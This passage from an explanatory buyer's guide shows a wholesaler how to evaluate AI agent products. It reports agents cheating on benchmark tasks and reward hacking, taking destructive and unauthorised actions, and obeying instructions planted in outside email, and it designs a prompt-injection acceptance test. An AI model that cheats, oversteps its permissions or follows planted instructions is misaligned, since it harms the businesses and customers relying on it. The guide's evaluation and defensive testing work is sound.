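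Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the bottom of the ranking, must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, so no single scenario can explain its score. The ranking is good evidence that it cheats far more than the leading models on tasks like these, but weak evidence for choosing Astra over Fable 5.2. Every model faced the same scenarios, so a buyer could learn more by comparing the models on those that most resemble its own work. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes the data for each of the 11 environments where the scenarios take place.

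Twenty-five scenarios also can't show how often an agent would cheat in an office. Even if each variant were run five times, as Gray Swan did, an agent with a perfect score could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios, by the calculation for clean tests. If the scenarios offer more opportunities to cheat than refunds do, an agent could also cheat much less often in the office than in the test.

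An agent's instructions can also change the rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Without a warning, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up the published solution. The strictest warning cut what he calls cheat propensity from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. A seller's instructions could similarly move a product far from its model's place in Gray Swan's ranking.

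Cheating is also only one way an agent can fail an honest user. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, 17.2% as destructive actions and 43.4% as overeagerness, with some reports in several categories. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the jobs that went well, so these shares aren't failure rates. But they suggest that a buyer who looked only at a cheating score would miss most of what users complain about.

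A cheating score also doesn't measure resistance to attack, because nobody is trying to mislead the agent in a cheating test. An agent could do every job without shortcuts and still obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. Faisal reports that the models rank differently on Gray Swan's test of planted instructions, where Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest. The wholesaler needs both results if its agent will read outside email.

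### Eight requests to a seller

1. **The exact versions of the model and the harness.** "Built on Claude Opus" could mean Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, or Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1%.
2. **The permissions used in the test.** If the tested agent needed approval for every payment and the wholesaler's will not, the result describes a safer system than the one on offer.
3. **The denominator.** The 37.1% that Kouremetis reports is a share of successful runs. Because the agents succeeded in only 41.5% of runs, it amounts to 15.4% of all runs.
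4. **The attempt budget, and whether the attackers adapted.** Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, after which a researcher's targeted attack worked about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.
5. **The judge's accuracy, with false alarms and missed failures stated separately.** The wholesaler needs both to correct the reported rate.
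6. **Raw counts for each scenario.** Faisal writes that attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which is impossible, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. The figure is more likely to be the share of attacks that worked within 15 attempts, and raw counts would settle the question.
7. **The share of legitimate tasks completed with the same settings.** A low harm rate may come from an agent that refuses too much.
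8. **New results after every significant update.** Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on three Gemini 4 models dated within nine days of each other in November 2026, so a product could change models several times between yearly audits.

Existing guidance gives the last request some support. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year and after significant changes. The group's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tell buyers to put their audit requirements in the contract and to track whether the problems an audit finds get fixed. A small firm may have little power to change a large seller's contract, but it can still ask the questions and prefer a seller that answers them.

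### A test on the wholesaler's own tools

The wholesaler can also run an acceptance test, a trial that the product must pass before the purchase is final. It could take 50 past jobs, replace the real names, and prepare three versions of each:

- the job as it happened
- the same job with a hidden problem, such as a record showing that the customer already has her money back
- the same job with a planted instruction in an email, asking the agent to send a message to an address that the wholesaler owns

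The planted instruction is harmless, but it shows whether the agent takes orders from strangers. Each product runs once through all 150 versions.

The agent should work in a copy of the office, with an invented mailbox and a payment tool that records requests without paying anyone. Someone has to check that the copy is cut off from the internet. In a UK safety evaluation, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The agent should have the permissions and standing instructions that the wholesaler plans to use, and the copy should return to its starting state after each episode.

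Before the first run, the wholesaler writes down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. A simple program can find forbidden payments and messages in the log. A person then reads every flagged episode and a sample of the rest. The wholesaler should not show the seller the scenarios, because the seller could adjust the product to pass them. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. After an update, the wholesaler can rerun the same jobs and add a few new ones.

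An office manager's planted instruction is probably much weaker than a professional attacker's. If the agent follows it, the buyer has a strong reason to reject the product or restrict its permissions, but an agent that ignores it may still be easy to hijack.

### Two products that swap places

Suppose two products give these results in the acceptance test.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
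| Ordinary jobs completed | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Wrong refunds, when there was a hidden problem | 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Planted instructions followed | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

If the agent handles only refunds the clerk requests and reads only the wholesaler's own records, planted instructions hardly matter. With 200 problem refunds a year at £86 each, the wholesaler would lose £688 a year with A and £2,752 with B, so A is the better choice.

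If the agent will also answer the inbox, the wholesaler might expect ten planted instructions a year, each of which could leak the customer list and cost £5,000. That adds £10,000 to A's expected loss and £1,000 to B's, bringing the totals to £10,688 for A and £3,752 for B.

Approval rules can reverse the order again. If the clerk has to approve every outgoing email and catches 95% of the leaks from either product, A's total falls to £1,188 and B's to £2,802.

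The test results are uncertain. If the products were equally good at spotting hidden problems, a gap as large as 2 against 8 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A gap as large as 10 against 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, so B's advantage against planted instructions is better established than A's advantage on refunds.

The wholesaler also doesn't know how many planted instructions will arrive, but it can work out how many would change its decision. If the measured rates are accurate and there is no approval step, B becomes the cheaper product at three planted instructions a year. That threshold rises to 46 a year if the clerk approves every email.
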